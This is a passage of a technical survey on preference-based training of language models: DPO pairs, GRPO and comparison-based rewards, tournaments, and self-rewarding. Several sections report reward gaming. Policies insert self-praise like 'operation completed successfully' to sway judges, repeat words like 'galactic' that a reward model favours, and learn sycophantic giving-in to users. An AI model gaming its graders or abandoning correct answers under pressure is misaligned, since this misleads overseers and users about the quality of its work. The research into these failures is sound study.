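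Qwen3 32B itself averaged 83.2, so the two answers were not both weaker than the student's. But the result does show that training a model to prefer another network's answers can help where training it to imitate them hurts. The developers suspect that the answers were worse than the ones the model had already learned from. The gains were uneven. The score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, rose from 58.8 to 66.3, but the score on IFEval, the test of checkable instructions, fell from 79.7 to 75.2.

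For the version that answers directly, the developers combined the size-based pairs with pairs that GPT-4.1 had judged. The first judged pairs did no better than older data, probably because most of the networks in the pool wrote good answers, so the pairs had little contrast. The developers then made sure that weak models answered every prompt, and used the worst answer as the rejected one. These pairs did much better, and combining them with the size-based pairs worked better than using either kind alone.

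Both kinds of pair favoured long answers. In the chat data, the developers therefore kept only pairs whose answers differed in length by at most 100 tokens. This lowered scores on mathematics tests somewhat, but at seven billion parameters the model with shorter answers was stronger after the later reinforcement-learning stage.

### Learning unwanted differences

Length is only one of the habits that can separate two networks. If one network writes every chosen answer and another writes every rejected one, any such habit helps to predict the winner. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculate how well. If a feature appears in a share $p_c$ of the chosen network's answers and $p_r$ of the rejected network's, a rule that looks only at this feature picks the winner with probability

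$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,|p_c - p_r|$$

For example, if the larger network uses bullet points in 80 per cent of its answers and the smaller one in 30 per cent, a model can identify the chosen answer 75 per cent of the time from bullet points alone. Collecting more pairs from the same two networks does not change this.

Curci and colleagues replaced the answers in the preference data for OLMo 2 1B, which came from many networks and a judge, with answers from a single pair of networks. The original data raised the model's average score on four benchmarks by 4.8 points from 38.75, while data from single pairs lowered it by 0.1 points on average. Data from single pairs also did worse than the original data on six other models. Length did not fully explain the poor results, because two of the pairs did poorly even though their chosen answers were not generally longer than the rejected ones. On school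 mathematics problems, formatting other than length separated chosen from rejected answers perfectly for one pair of networks and fairly well for another.

Drawing the answers from nine networks, still without a judge, worked better than the average single pair for three of the four models tested. The results were still well below those with judged data, which conflicts with Geng and colleagues' finding that a single pair can match judged data. The disagreement is unresolved because Curci and colleagues did not test the Qwen 2.5 pairs that had worked so well, and they also used different starting models and training settings.

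*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. For OLMo 3 7B, the rate rose from 12 to 32 per cent during DPO. Training on only the size-based pairs produced a rate of 35 per cent, and swapping the chosen and rejected answers in those pairs produced 0.6 per cent. Qwen3 32B, the source of the chosen answers, abandoned correct answers 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B.

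The training data contained almost no conversations in which a user corrected a fact, and none in which the model wrongly gave in. The model must have learned the habit of giving in from answers that looked harmless. Imitating the chosen answers increased the habit less than half as much as DPO did. This fits the headings experiment, where DPO exaggerated a difference that imitation would only have copied.

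In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Nemotron-8B on reasoning tasks, using pairs of answers from two weak models. The gains were similar to those from pairs written by the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, whose final answers had been checked. They then used one model, Nemotron-4B, to write all the answers and varied which were correct. Every combination raised the average mathematics score, from about 71.1 to between 71.9 and 73.0, even when the chosen answer was wrong and the rejected one right. Lee and colleagues conclude that the quality of the reasoning matters as well as the final answer. Some of the gain may also be a general effect of DPO training on such answers, regardless of which one is chosen.

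Pairing a stronger network's answers with those of a smaller version doesn't always help either. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) reports that training on pairs that preferred a 7B search model's answers over those of its 3B version lowered Qwen3-8B's score on a question-answering test by 1.3 points. The suggested reason is that the two search models had trained on tasks of different difficulty and so had learned different things.

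### Rating an outside answer alongside the model's own

Pairs written entirely by other networks may miss the policy's own mistakes. The practical version of Direct Nash Optimization, the method from Rosset and colleagues, compares the policy's samples with an answer from a stronger network. Tsai and colleagues reimplemented it in experiments that they ran in 2024. They split about 64,000 UltraFeedback prompts into three parts and used one part in each of three rounds:

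1. The current policy writes five answers to each prompt, and the researchers add one from GPT-4o.
2. GPT-4o rates all six together on a scale from 0 to 6.
3. Each answer rated 5 or 6 becomes the chosen answer in pairs with all those rated at least two points lower. A one-point lead is enough when the policy's answer beats GPT-4o's, because GPT-4o tends to rate its own text highly.
4. The researchers add old pairs, up to 30 per cent of the previous round's training set and 15 per cent of the one before.
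5. The policy trains on all these pairs with DPO, using its version from the start of the round as the reference.

The outside answer can lose, unlike the demonstration in SPIN. In the first round with Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o's answer won 25,093 of the selected pairs against the policy's answers and lost 2,373. By the third round it won 6,057 and lost 7,602. The outside answer thus supplied fewer of the winners as training went on, though the policy had not necessarily overtaken GPT-4o, because the policy had five attempts at each prompt and needed a smaller lead.

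Tsai and colleagues tested each version on AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4o as both opponent and judge.

| Model | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, start | 31.7 | 35.5 | 2,237 |
| Round 1 | 39.0 | 43.0 | 3,281 |
| Round 2 | 41.6 | 44.7 | 3,626 |
| Round 3 | 45.3 | 48.3 | 3,786 |
| Mistral 7B, start | 6.8 | 5.5 | 1,375 |
| Round 1 | 9.9 | 10.6 | 2,424 |
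| Round 2 | 13.6 | 13.5 | 5,365 |
| Round 3 | 18.4 | 18.5 | 7,506 |

The trained Llama model scored above Llama 3.1 70B, which had a length-controlled win rate of 41.4. Ordinary DPO on UltraFeedback's existing answers reached only 37.0 for Llama and 7.1 for Mistral. When larger models from the same families replaced GPT-4o as the rater, the final scores were 40.1 for Llama and 16.3 for Mistral. The rating step therefore doesn't need GPT-4o, although Tsai and colleagues did not record which network wrote the outside answers in those runs.

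### Growth in answer length

Mistral's answers became more than five times as long over three rounds. Rosset and colleagues had also seen lengths at least double in their own runs. GPT-4o's rating instructions reserved the top two points for succinct answers, so the growth did not come from an explicit preference for length, but GPT-4o may have favoured long answers anyway.

Another run suggests that the policy was not simply copying longer winners. Tsai and colleagues trained a version of Llama only on pairs in which GPT-4o's answer had won. GPT-4o's answers were typically shorter than the policy's, yet the trained model's answers still averaged 4,802 characters. The DPO loss may partly explain the length, because lowering the probability of the policy's usual answers can also make the policy less likely to stop where those answers stop. In Llama's main run, about 5 per cent of the final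 answers reached or came close to the 4,096-token limit, so some of them broke off before the end.

### Why the two win rates disagree

Tsai and colleagues then removed parts of the procedure in a separate configuration, which had its own full run. The replay test started from a model that had already had imitation training, so it needs a different comparison.

| Llama 3.1 8B after three rounds | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length in characters |
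|---|---|---|---|
| Full procedure | 43.9 | 41.8 | 5,324 |
| No outside answer | 37.0 | 40.9 | 2,648 |
| Outside answer always wins | 35.2 | 42.0 | 3,207 |
| Imitation first, with replay | 44.9 | 45.1 | 4,342 |
| Imitation first, without replay | 35.0 | 41.6 | 2,489 |

The length-controlled win rate falls by 6.9 points when the outside answer is removed, by 8.7 when that answer is always marked as the winner, and by 9.9, compared with the matching run, when replay is removed. The raw win rate barely changes in the first two cases and falls by 3.5 points in the third. Against an older version of GPT-4, removing the outside answer raises the raw win rate from 64.2 to 66.2 but lowers the length-controlled rate from 69.5 to 55.4.

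AlpacaEval's length correction estimates how often a model would have won if its answers had been as long as the opponent's, based on how length relates to winning in that model's own results. Suppose two models each win 42 per cent of comparisons, and half of each model's answers are much longer than the opponent's while the other half are about the same length. The first model wins 50 per cent with its long answers and 34 per cent with the others, and the second wins 40 and 44 per cent. Their length-controlled scores would be near 34 and 44 per cent.

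Something similar probably happened here. The length correction raised the score of the full run, which suggests that the longest answers did relatively badly, perhaps because some rambled or broke off. It lowered the scores of the runs without the outside answer or replay, as it would if longer answers won more often. Average length alone doesn't determine the correction. When the full procedure was run with three samples per prompt instead of five, answers averaged only 2,700 characters, but the correction still raised the score from 41.4 to 46.0.

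The correction also varied between runs of almost the same procedure. It lowered the score by about three points in the main Llama run, and by about five in a run with separate training scripts and a cap on the number of steps. The second run used the full method, yet its length-controlled score was 37.7, close to the score without the outside answer. A drop of six or seven points after removing a part of the method is therefore weak evidence that the part mattered.

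The evidence for replay is somewhat stronger, because removing it lowered both measures against both opponents. However, the raw drop of 3.5 points against GPT-4o is only about one and a half standard errors. Tsai and colleagues suggest that a policy that no longer sees old pairs returns to behaviour that earlier rounds had penalised, much as a game-playing program can lose its ability to beat an old opponent, but they did not check the answers for this. Even without the outside answer, Llama scored 5.3 points above its starting point, so rating the policy's own samples was probably enough to produce part of the gain.

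### GPT-4o as teacher, judge and opponent

In the main runs, GPT-4o wrote the outside answers, rated all the candidates, judged the final test and supplied the opposing answers. Model judges tend to favour text that resembles their own, so some of the improvement may come from the trained models sounding more like GPT-4o. Using the older GPT-4 as an opponent doesn't rule this out, because GPT-4o was still the judge. Tsai and colleagues call for a judge from outside the GPT family and for tests of whether the models lost other abilities.

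Tsai and colleagues also trained each configuration only once, so we don't know how much the scores would vary by chance. Scores differed by 5 to 10 points between the two learning rates they tried. The paper doesn't make clear whether they chose the learning rate using the same benchmark they report. If they did, the results are somewhat optimistic.

The study also did not train a model to imitate GPT-4o's answers to the same prompts, the kind of baseline that made Geng and colleagues' results informative. Its imitation baseline learned from UltraFeedback's older answers and reached 33.7 for Llama. Imitating GPT-4o's answers might have worked considerably better, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from training on comparisons and how much from having GPT-4o's answers.

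## Comparisons within one batch of samples during reinforcement learning

DPO and SPPO learn from two answers at a time and ignore any others that the policy wrote. Reinforcement learning can use all the answers the policy writes to a prompt by comparing each one with the rest of the group. A run has hundreds of small updates instead of a few large rounds, so the answers being compared come from a policy that is at most a few steps old.

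### GRPO's group baseline

Most of these methods build on *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024 for mathematics. The policy writes $G$ answers to a prompt, and an answer key, a reward model or a prompted language model gives each one a score $R_i$. The *advantage* of an answer is its score minus the group's average $\bar R$, divided by the standard deviation of the group's scores:

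$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\mathrm{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

Training raises the probability of every token in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it in answers with a negative one. The policy may be updated several times on the same batch, so GRPO stops pushing a token's probability up once it has risen by a set proportion, such as 20 per cent, since the answer was sampled, and stops pushing it down once it has fallen by the same proportion. A KL penalty restrains the policy's total drift from the starting model.

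Older methods train a second network to predict the policy's expected score on each prompt. GRPO instead uses the average score of a group of the policy's own samples for that prompt. In a group of four, the difference between an answer's score and the group average, $R_i - \bar R$, is three quarters of the difference between that score and the average of the other three. GRPO therefore compares each answer with the others even if the judge scores each one separately.

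The table shows four possible groups of four answers, scored out of ten.

| Scores | Average | Score minus average | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 7, 6, 6 | 7 | +2, 0, −1, −1 | +1.63, 0, −0.82, −0.82 |
| 3, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | +2, 0, −1, −1 | +1.63, 0, −0.82, −0.82 |
| 6.1, 6.0, 6.0, 5.9 | 6 | +0.1, 0, 0, −0.1 | +1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 |
| 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

The best answer in the second group is poor, yet training reinforces it as strongly as the 9 in the first group. In the third group, dividing by the standard deviation turns differences of a tenth of a point, which may be noise, into a full-sized update. Some versions of GRPO omit this division.

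The last group produces no update. This happens often with an answer key, since the answers to an easy problem may all be right and those to a hard one all wrong. A variant called DAPO discards such prompts and samples others until the batch is full. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) used this filter in *Writing-Zero* while training a judge of creative writing. Late in the run it was discarding more than 95 per cent of the data, which slowed training so much that they stopped early.

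In *Open Rubric System*, the same team at Alibaba (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) later found that rewarding the least bad answer could make training unstable. They trained a model to edit the written guidelines that a judge follows, and scored each edited version by how often the judge then agreed with people. Many edits made the guidelines worse, and the worst ones lowered the average score, so GRPO gave positive advantages to edits that were only mildly harmful. The team then trained the model on only the best 4 of every 32 edits, which made progress steadier. But this rule still reinforces four edits when all 32 are harmful.

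### A random member of the group as opponent

Creative writing has no answer key, and a judge that scores stories one at a time may score them inconsistently. It can be easier to say which of two stories is better. *Writing-Zero* therefore replaces GRPO's scores with comparisons, using *bootstrapped relative policy optimisation* (BRPO). The policy writes 16 answers to a prompt, and BRPO picks one of them at random as the *pivot*. The judge compares every answer with the pivot and gives both a score from 0 to 10. An answer that scores higher than the pivot gets an advantage of +1, and any other result gives −1. If the judge votes more than once, the answer must score higher in every vote to get +1.

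Suppose the judge's verdicts on a group of four answers are consistent with the scores 9, 7, 6 and 6. The advantages then depend on which answer is the pivot.

| Pivot | Answer scoring 9 | Answer scoring 7 | One answer scoring 6 | The other scoring 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 9 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| The 7 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Either 6 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Average over all four pivots | +0.5 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

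Jia and colleagues state that BRPO's advantages have an average of zero, so they do not subtract a group mean. This would follow from the fact that a policy's win rate against itself is one half, if every comparison had one winner and one loser. In the example, however, the average is −0.375. A tie counts as a loss for the answer whichever of the two is the pivot, and so does a split vote. The pivot also gets −1, because the formula compares it with itself and it can't score higher than itself. If a share $s$ of the comparisons between different answers end in ties or split votes, the expected average is

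$$-\frac{1 + (G-1)s}{G}$$

For a group of 16, this is −0.06 without ties and −0.25 if a fifth of the comparisons are tied or split. A judge that favours the answer shown first can shift the average too. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wrote example verdicts for training the *Writing-Zero* judge, preferred the first answer about 60 per cent of the time. Jia and colleagues trained their judge on both orders until its preference was close to even.

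Lowering every sample's advantage by the same amount does little harm, because the effect cancels out on average and only adds noise. The treatment of ties matters more. Suppose a win against the pivot scores +1 and a tie or a loss scores −1. A safe answer that wins 40 per cent of the time, ties 40 per cent and loses 20 per cent has an average advantage of −0.2. A riskier answer that wins 45 per cent and loses 55 per cent averages −0.1, so training favours it even though it loses nearly three times as often. If ties scored 0 instead, the safe answer would average +0.2 and training would favour it.

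An unusually strong or weak pivot gives nearly every answer the same advantage. BRPO removes the worst cases by discarding any prompt for which at least 13 of the 16 advantages are equal. Jia and colleagues had considered using a good answer from an earlier step as the opponent, but the policy improved so quickly that such an answer became too easy to beat.

### Pivots, full pairings and tournaments

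Comparing every answer with every other gives a more reliable ranking than comparing each one with a single pivot answer, but the number of comparisons grows with the square of the group size. A knockout tournament needs only as many comparisons as the pivot method.

| Scheme | Judgments for $G$ answers | 8 answers | 16 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score each answer separately | $G$ | 8 | 16 |
| Single pivot | $G-1$ | 7 | 15 |
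| One knockout tournament | $G-1$ | 7 | 15 |
| All pairs | $G(G-1)/2$ | 28 | 120 |

Asking the judge about each pair in both orders doubles the numbers in the last three rows. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) does this for both the pivot and all-pairs schemes. It also sets the pivot's score to its average across all its comparisons, which avoids BRPO's automatic −1.

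In *Tournament-GRPO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write research reports using web search. The policy wrote eight reports per prompt, and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judged them against criteria that GPT-4o had written. In the basic tournament, the eight reports meet in four random pairs. Each winner gets a point and advances, so the overall winner ends with three points and the runner-up with two. The second-best report has a one-in-seven chance of meeting the best in the first round and getting no points, so Yang and colleagues repeat the tournament with new draws, add up the points, and rescale the totals to between 0 and 1 before applying GRPO.

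The scores below are from Deep Research Bench, a test of long reports. The untrained model scored 32.1. The first row is the average score of five methods that score each report separately.

| Reward | Judgments per prompt | Training hours, first pass | Score after one pass | Score after two passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 8 | 11.5 | 39.0 | 39.8 |
| All pairs | 28 | 88.6 | 46.3 | 50.6 |
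| One tournament | 7 | 59.7 | 42.4 | 50.2 |
| Two tournaments | 14 | 62.9 | 51.0 | 53.0 |
| Three tournaments | 21 | 67.8 | 52.3 | 47.8 |
| Four tournaments | 28 | 73.1 | 46.3 | 55.0 |

Comparisons beat separate scores on average, but results varied widely. After two passes, a separate-score method that normalises each criterion on its own reached 50.7, matching the result from comparing all pairs. Ordinary GRPO with a single overall score rose to 38.6 after the first pass, then fell to 32.1 after the second.

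No comparison scheme is clearly the best. Three tournaments produced the best result in the table after one pass and the worst of the comparison schemes after two. More repeats should give a more accurate ranking, so this irregular pattern suggests that scores vary by several points from run to run, and Yang and colleagues generally ran each setting once. The judge used in training also scored the final test, so some of the gains may come from fitting that judge's preferences. One tournament used fewer judgments than separate scoring but took five times as long, so the number of judgments is a poor guide to the time needed.

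*Open Rubric System* gives cleaner evidence that comparing helps, because it keeps the judge and principles the same and changes only whether the judge scores answers separately or against a pivot. The average on five public tests was 68.4 with a conventional reward model, 69.4 with separate scores and 71.3 with comparisons. Most of the gain from comparisons over the reward model came from one test of how well a model judges writing, where the score rose from 43.8 to 54.4. The score on EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding, fell by a point.

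### Reward gaming in Writing-Zero

Jia and colleagues used BRPO to train Qwen3-32B-Base, a model trained only to predict text. Their judge started as the same model. They trained it on 1,000 example critiques and then on about 10,000 pairs of texts with known human preferences. The judge writes out its criteria and a critique before giving scores. The baseline was ordinary GRPO with a conventional reward model trained on 200,000 pairs.

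Language models trained against a reward model often add a passage explaining how well their text meets the request, because the reward model scores answers higher when they include one. The last column shows how much of the average answer was this kind of explanation.

| Model | In-house writing test | WritingBench | Self-explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B-Base, start | 1.23 | 6.89 | – |
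| GRPO with the reward model | 2.83 | 8.87 | 22% |
| BRPO with the comparing judge (Writing-Zero) | 3.84 | 8.29 | 4% |
| A separate model after imitation training | 3.31 | 8.56 | 10% |

The baseline's answers were also 45 per cent longer than Writing-Zero's, and some became unreadable early in training. The baseline nevertheless scored highest on WritingBench, a public test marked by a language model, so an outside benchmark can reward the same faults as the judge used in training. The in-house test uses another reward model, which Jia and colleagues trained on human preferences for that test and found to agree well with human judgements.

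One combination of judge and algorithm resisted gaming much better than another, but the judge, its training data and the algorithm all changed together, so the results don't show which was responsible. Training with the comparing judge under GRPO, or with the reward model under BRPO, would help separate their effects. Surprisingly, the comparing judge was the less accurate of the two, agreeing with people on 57.5 per cent of creative-writing pairs, compared with 64.7 per cent for the reward model. Accuracy on a fixed set of pairs therefore seems to be a poor guide to how well a judge resists gaming when a policy is trained against it.

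The human evaluation is less striking. It used models that had already been through imitation training, a setting where the baseline had not broken down. On 166 prompts, people preferred the BRPO model to its starting point 47 times and preferred the starting point 13 times. Against the model trained with GRPO and the reward model, the BRPO model won 28 times, lost 18 and tied 120. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large between wins and losses nearly one time in five.

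### Penalties added during training

A developer can also keep the reward model and correct its errors as they appear. In October 2026, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues tested one such method, Dynalize, in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. They trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B to reply to patients as a counsellor and, separately, to write short stories. The reward models were trained on the preferences of clinical psychologists and story readers, respectively. Each run used GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, and had 200 steps with 16 answers to each of 32 prompts.

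The outside tests were MindEval, which rates simulated counselling conversations from 1 to 6, and EQ-Bench Creative Writing, which rates stories out of 100. "Late average" in the table is the mean over steps 150 to 200.

| Task and reward | Best score on outside test | Late average | Last step | Reward model's score, late average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
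| Counselling, Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.84 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
| Stories, reward model only | 58.9 | 56.0 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Stories, Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.8 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

When training used the reward model alone, the reward model's score kept rising while the outside scores rose and then fell. The share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60 per cent. By the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Habits also spread into the reasoning that the model writes before its answer, although the reward model never scored that reasoning. In the story task, the share of reasoning texts that named the Reddit forum where the prompts originated rose from 1 to 59 per cent.

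Dynalize looks for such habits during training. Every five steps, the language model GLM 5.2 reads 32 recent answers, marked as above or below their group's average, and looks for flaws that are common among the high scorers. If it finds one in at least two groups, it writes a description, and the description joins a list of penalties unless an existing one already covers the flaw. A smaller model then checks every new answer against the list. The reward becomes

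$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{RM}}(x,y) - \lambda \sum_{j} h_j(x,y)$$

where $r_{\text{RM}}$ is the reward model's score, $h_j$ is 1 if the answer has flaw $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. Dynalize drops a penalty once no sampled answer triggers it. The counselling run produced 20 penalties, including ones for asking several questions at once and for offering patients a menu of options.

GRPO compares answers within a group, so it matters when a penalty is applied. For example, a reward model might score four answers at 1.2, 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6.

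| | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Reply 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage without a penalty | +0.3 | +0.1 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| If replies 1 and 2 have the flaw | +0.05 | −0.15 | +0.15 | −0.05 |
| If all four have the flaw | +0.3 | +0.1 | −0.1 | −0.3 |

When every reply in a batch has the flaw, the penalty lowers each score and the batch average by the same amount, so it cancels out. A penalty for "galactic" would have had little effect once nearly every story contained the word, whereas Dynalize could act while some stories still lacked the word.

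GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and judged the outside tests, which might have favoured Dynalize. Baldo and colleagues had two other models rate the same counselling conversations, and Dynalize's late advantage was 0.46 and 0.64 points, compared with 0.45 from GLM 5.2's ratings. The advantage was mostly in style, at 1.14 points on the criterion for repeated phrases and formulaic structure and 0.19 on clinical accuracy. Stopping the ordinary run at its best step would have recovered about two thirds of the late difference in counselling, but the developer would need a trustworthy outside test to know when to stop. Dynalize's scores also fell slightly after their peak.

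Retraining the reward model did not solve the problem. Baldo and colleagues added about 15,000 pairs in which the rejected reply had one of the discovered flaws, and repeated the training. The MindEval score again rose and fell, and the policy exploited mostly different flaws. The new reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs was 78.6 per cent, almost the same as the old one's 78.5, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed that the policy could still exploit it.

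### Answers that praise themselves

The explanations in *Writing-Zero* came after a real attempt at the task, but in *Qwen-AgentWorld*, by Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026), the policy put praise inside the answer itself. The team was training a model to predict what a computer would display after a command or a click. A language model rated each prediction from 1 to 5 on five criteria, including factual accuracy and format, and training used GSPO, a relative of GRPO. The policy learned to add phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" and to repeat key terms from the judge's instructions. Both raised its scores without making the predictions more accurate.

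The developers made three changes. They told the judge to identify the parts of a display that have only one correct form and mark those by exact match, so praise there adds no points. They showed the judge only the predicted display, so praise in the policy's reasoning can't affect the score. For part of the data, they used a program to check the prediction and give it either 0 or 25 points, on the same scale as the judge's total. They combined the judge's scores and the program's in a nine-to-one ratio.

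No wording can influence the program, but at that ratio its check may carry little weight. If the nine-to-one weighting applies within a single reward, passing the check is worth 2.5 points, while praise that raised all five of the judge's ratings by one would be worth 4.5. Exact matching probably does more against praise, since it removes the benefit directly.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* also describes an attempt to use comparisons. The judge saw the real display and chose the prediction closer to it, either the policy's or the starting model's. Training converged slowly because each verdict carried little information and the judge was inconsistent when both predictions were plausible. This task has a correct answer to compare with, so relative judgments have less of an advantage over separate scores than they do for stories.

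*Open Rubric System* uses rule checks in a similar way for open-ended requests. It adds a fixed amount to the pivot comparison score for each checkable requirement that an answer meets, such as a word limit, and subtracts the same amount for each one it misses. The rules don't measure how good a story is, but they stop the policy from winning comparisons with answers that don't follow the request.

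### Keeping variety within the group

GRPO relies on differences between the answers in a group, but it tends to remove them by repeatedly reinforcing the same kind of answer. Cao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation*, add a reward for answers that differ from the rest of their group. They trained three small Qwen models to answer in the voice of a given character. Their method pairs the answers in a group at random and has a judge compare each pair in both orders. If the two verdicts disagree, the method drops both answers from training, which avoids BRPO's bias against ties. Among the winners, shorter answers get a higher reward.

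The reward for variety uses an embedding model to measure how far apart the answers are in meaning. Let $d_i$ be the distance of answer $i$ from the centre of its subgroup. The reward is

$$R_i^{\text{div}} = \frac{d_i - d_{\min}}{d_{\max} - d_{\min}}$$

so the most typical answer gets 0 and the most unusual gets 1. Cao and colleagues add this to the comparison reward with an adjustable weight. To measure variety, they counted how many clusters of similar meaning the model's answers to one prompt formed.

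| Model | Before training | After GRPO | With the variety reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 3.28 | 1.98 | 2.27 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 4.08 | 2.39 | 3.02 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 3.53 | 1.39 | 2.04 |

The method kept more variety than GRPO on all three models but never restored the original level. On the 3B model, removing only the variety reward reduced the number of clusters from 2.27 to 1.84, so that reward has an effect of its own. It also lowered the score for basic answer quality, which was 2.60 with the reward and 2.81 without it, compared with 3.11 before any training. The score for staying in character barely changed. When Cao and colleagues kept the variety reward but replaced the comparisons with ordinary scores, the answers formed 7.67 clusters and the score for staying in character fell from 4.99 to 4.22. The variety formula gives an unusual answer full credit even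 when it is unusual because it is irrelevant.

The formula also sets the variety reward to zero for every answer in a subgroup if all the distances in that subgroup are nearly equal, since rescaling tiny differences would mostly reward noise. But near-identical answers have nearly equal distances too, so the reward is also zero when variety has already collapsed.

For problems with a checkable answer, Aggarwal and colleagues encourage varied solutions without measuring variety. They train the policy to produce sets of solutions in which at least one is correct, and then train it to combine each set into a final answer. A second correct solution doesn't increase the reward for producing a set, which weakens the incentive to repeat a method that already works and strengthens the incentive to try others where that method fails.

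## Experiments in which the model judges its own samples

A separate, fixed judge limits what the policy can learn because the judge's accuracy never improves. Some developers therefore have the policy grade its own answers under a different prompt. They hope that the model's judging will improve along with its writing. But the model may grade its own mistakes highly, and training would then make those mistakes more common.

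### Self-Rewarding Language Models

The method's name comes from Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, who used Meta's Llama 2 70B. They first fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written examples of following instructions and 1,630 examples of grading. An earlier version of the model wrote the grading examples, and the researchers kept only those that ranked the answers as people had. Each round of self-rewarding then had four steps:

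1. A fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, writes new prompts.
2. The policy writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The policy grades every answer three times on a scale from 0 to 5. Its instructions award points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise.
4. The researchers average the grades, pair the best answer with the worst, and train the next version on these pairs with DPO.

They ran two such rounds, with 3,964 and 6,942 pairs.

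| | Before | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| Agreement with human rankings of pairs | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average answer length | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| MT-Bench, mathematics, code and reasoning | 3.83 | 4.05 | 4.17 |
| MT-Bench, other subjects | 8.55 | 8.79 | 9.10 |
| GSM8K | 60.27 | 59.29 | 57.70 |

The final model beat Claude 2 and one early version of GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, though that comparison is now only of historical interest. The model's improvement as a judge attracted more attention, because nobody had added new grading examples during the two rounds, but the improvement was small. The original grading examples had already raised agreement with people from 65.1 to 78.7 per cent, so human rankings improved the judge far more than self-rewarding did.

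The answers more than doubled in length, and the win rates are not corrected for this. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the added length may have raised the win rates, and leave open whether the model was gaming its own reward. They also compared answers to 50 prompts blind, and the later versions had a growing advantage over a model trained only by imitation. The method helped little with mathematics and logic, which they take as a sign that it mainly helps a model use what it already knows. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) also describes existing self-rewarding methods as poor at mathematics.

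The researchers also used verdicts from an outside model, Claude 2, to decide when to stop training. Every 200 steps, Claude 2 compared the newest answers with the previous ones.

A later run with a newer model suggests that the gains level off. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) includes a self-rewarding baseline that started from Llama 3 8B Instruct and controlled for length. Its length-controlled win rate rose from 22.92 per cent to 26.93, 30.38, 34.87 and 35.49 over four rounds, and the last round added only 0.6 points. Answers stayed at about 2,000 characters, so self-rewarding doesn't have to produce ever longer answers.

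### Why the learning signal fades

One reason for the slowdown is that the best and worst samples become harder to tell apart. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran four rounds of self-rewarding on Llama 3.1 8B and had GPT-4o-mini score the pairs the policy had selected. The score gap between chosen and rejected answers shrank ninefold. As training removes the policy's worst behavior, even its lowest-graded sample becomes fairly good.

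The smaller difference could also mean that the policy's grades agreed less and less with GPT-4o-mini's. But the model's internal representations of the two answers became more similar too, which supports the first explanation.

DPO learns from the difference between two gradients, one for each answer. Wang and colleagues bound the size of this difference:

$$\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\| \le C\,\|h_w - h_l\|$$

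Here $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the representations of the chosen and rejected answers, and $C$ depends on the pair. If the representations converge while $C$ stays bounded, the update shrinks to zero. The proof treats each text's representation as fixed, but training a real network also changes the representations. The proof is therefore more useful for explaining the trend than for predicting its speed.

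Wang and colleagues say that this process makes training collapse, but their own baseline did not collapse. Its AlpacaEval win rate rose every round, while its scores on Arena-Hard and MT-Bench fell slightly in the fourth.

### Rejected answers from the past, chosen answers from the future

Their repair takes the two answers from different versions of the model. Each round has two phases:

1. The current model and the initial model each write seven answers to a prompt, and the current model grades all fourteen. Its own best answer becomes the chosen one. The rejected answer is the lowest-graded of the fourteen, whichever model wrote it. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model.
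2. The future model writes seven more answers, which the current model grades. If the best of these beats the chosen answer from the first phase, it takes that answer's place. The researchers then discard the future model and train the current one on the improved pairs.

Each round of this method needs two training runs, so Wang and colleagues compared two rounds of it with four of ordinary self-rewarding. They measured raw win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4o as the judge. The model scored 5.96 per cent before the first round.

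| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding | 10.99 | 15.71 | 17.08 | 19.69 |
| With rejected answers from the initial model | 11.61 | 19.69 | 27.20 | 29.06 |
| With the future model's chosen answers as well | 19.07 | 29.44 | – | – |

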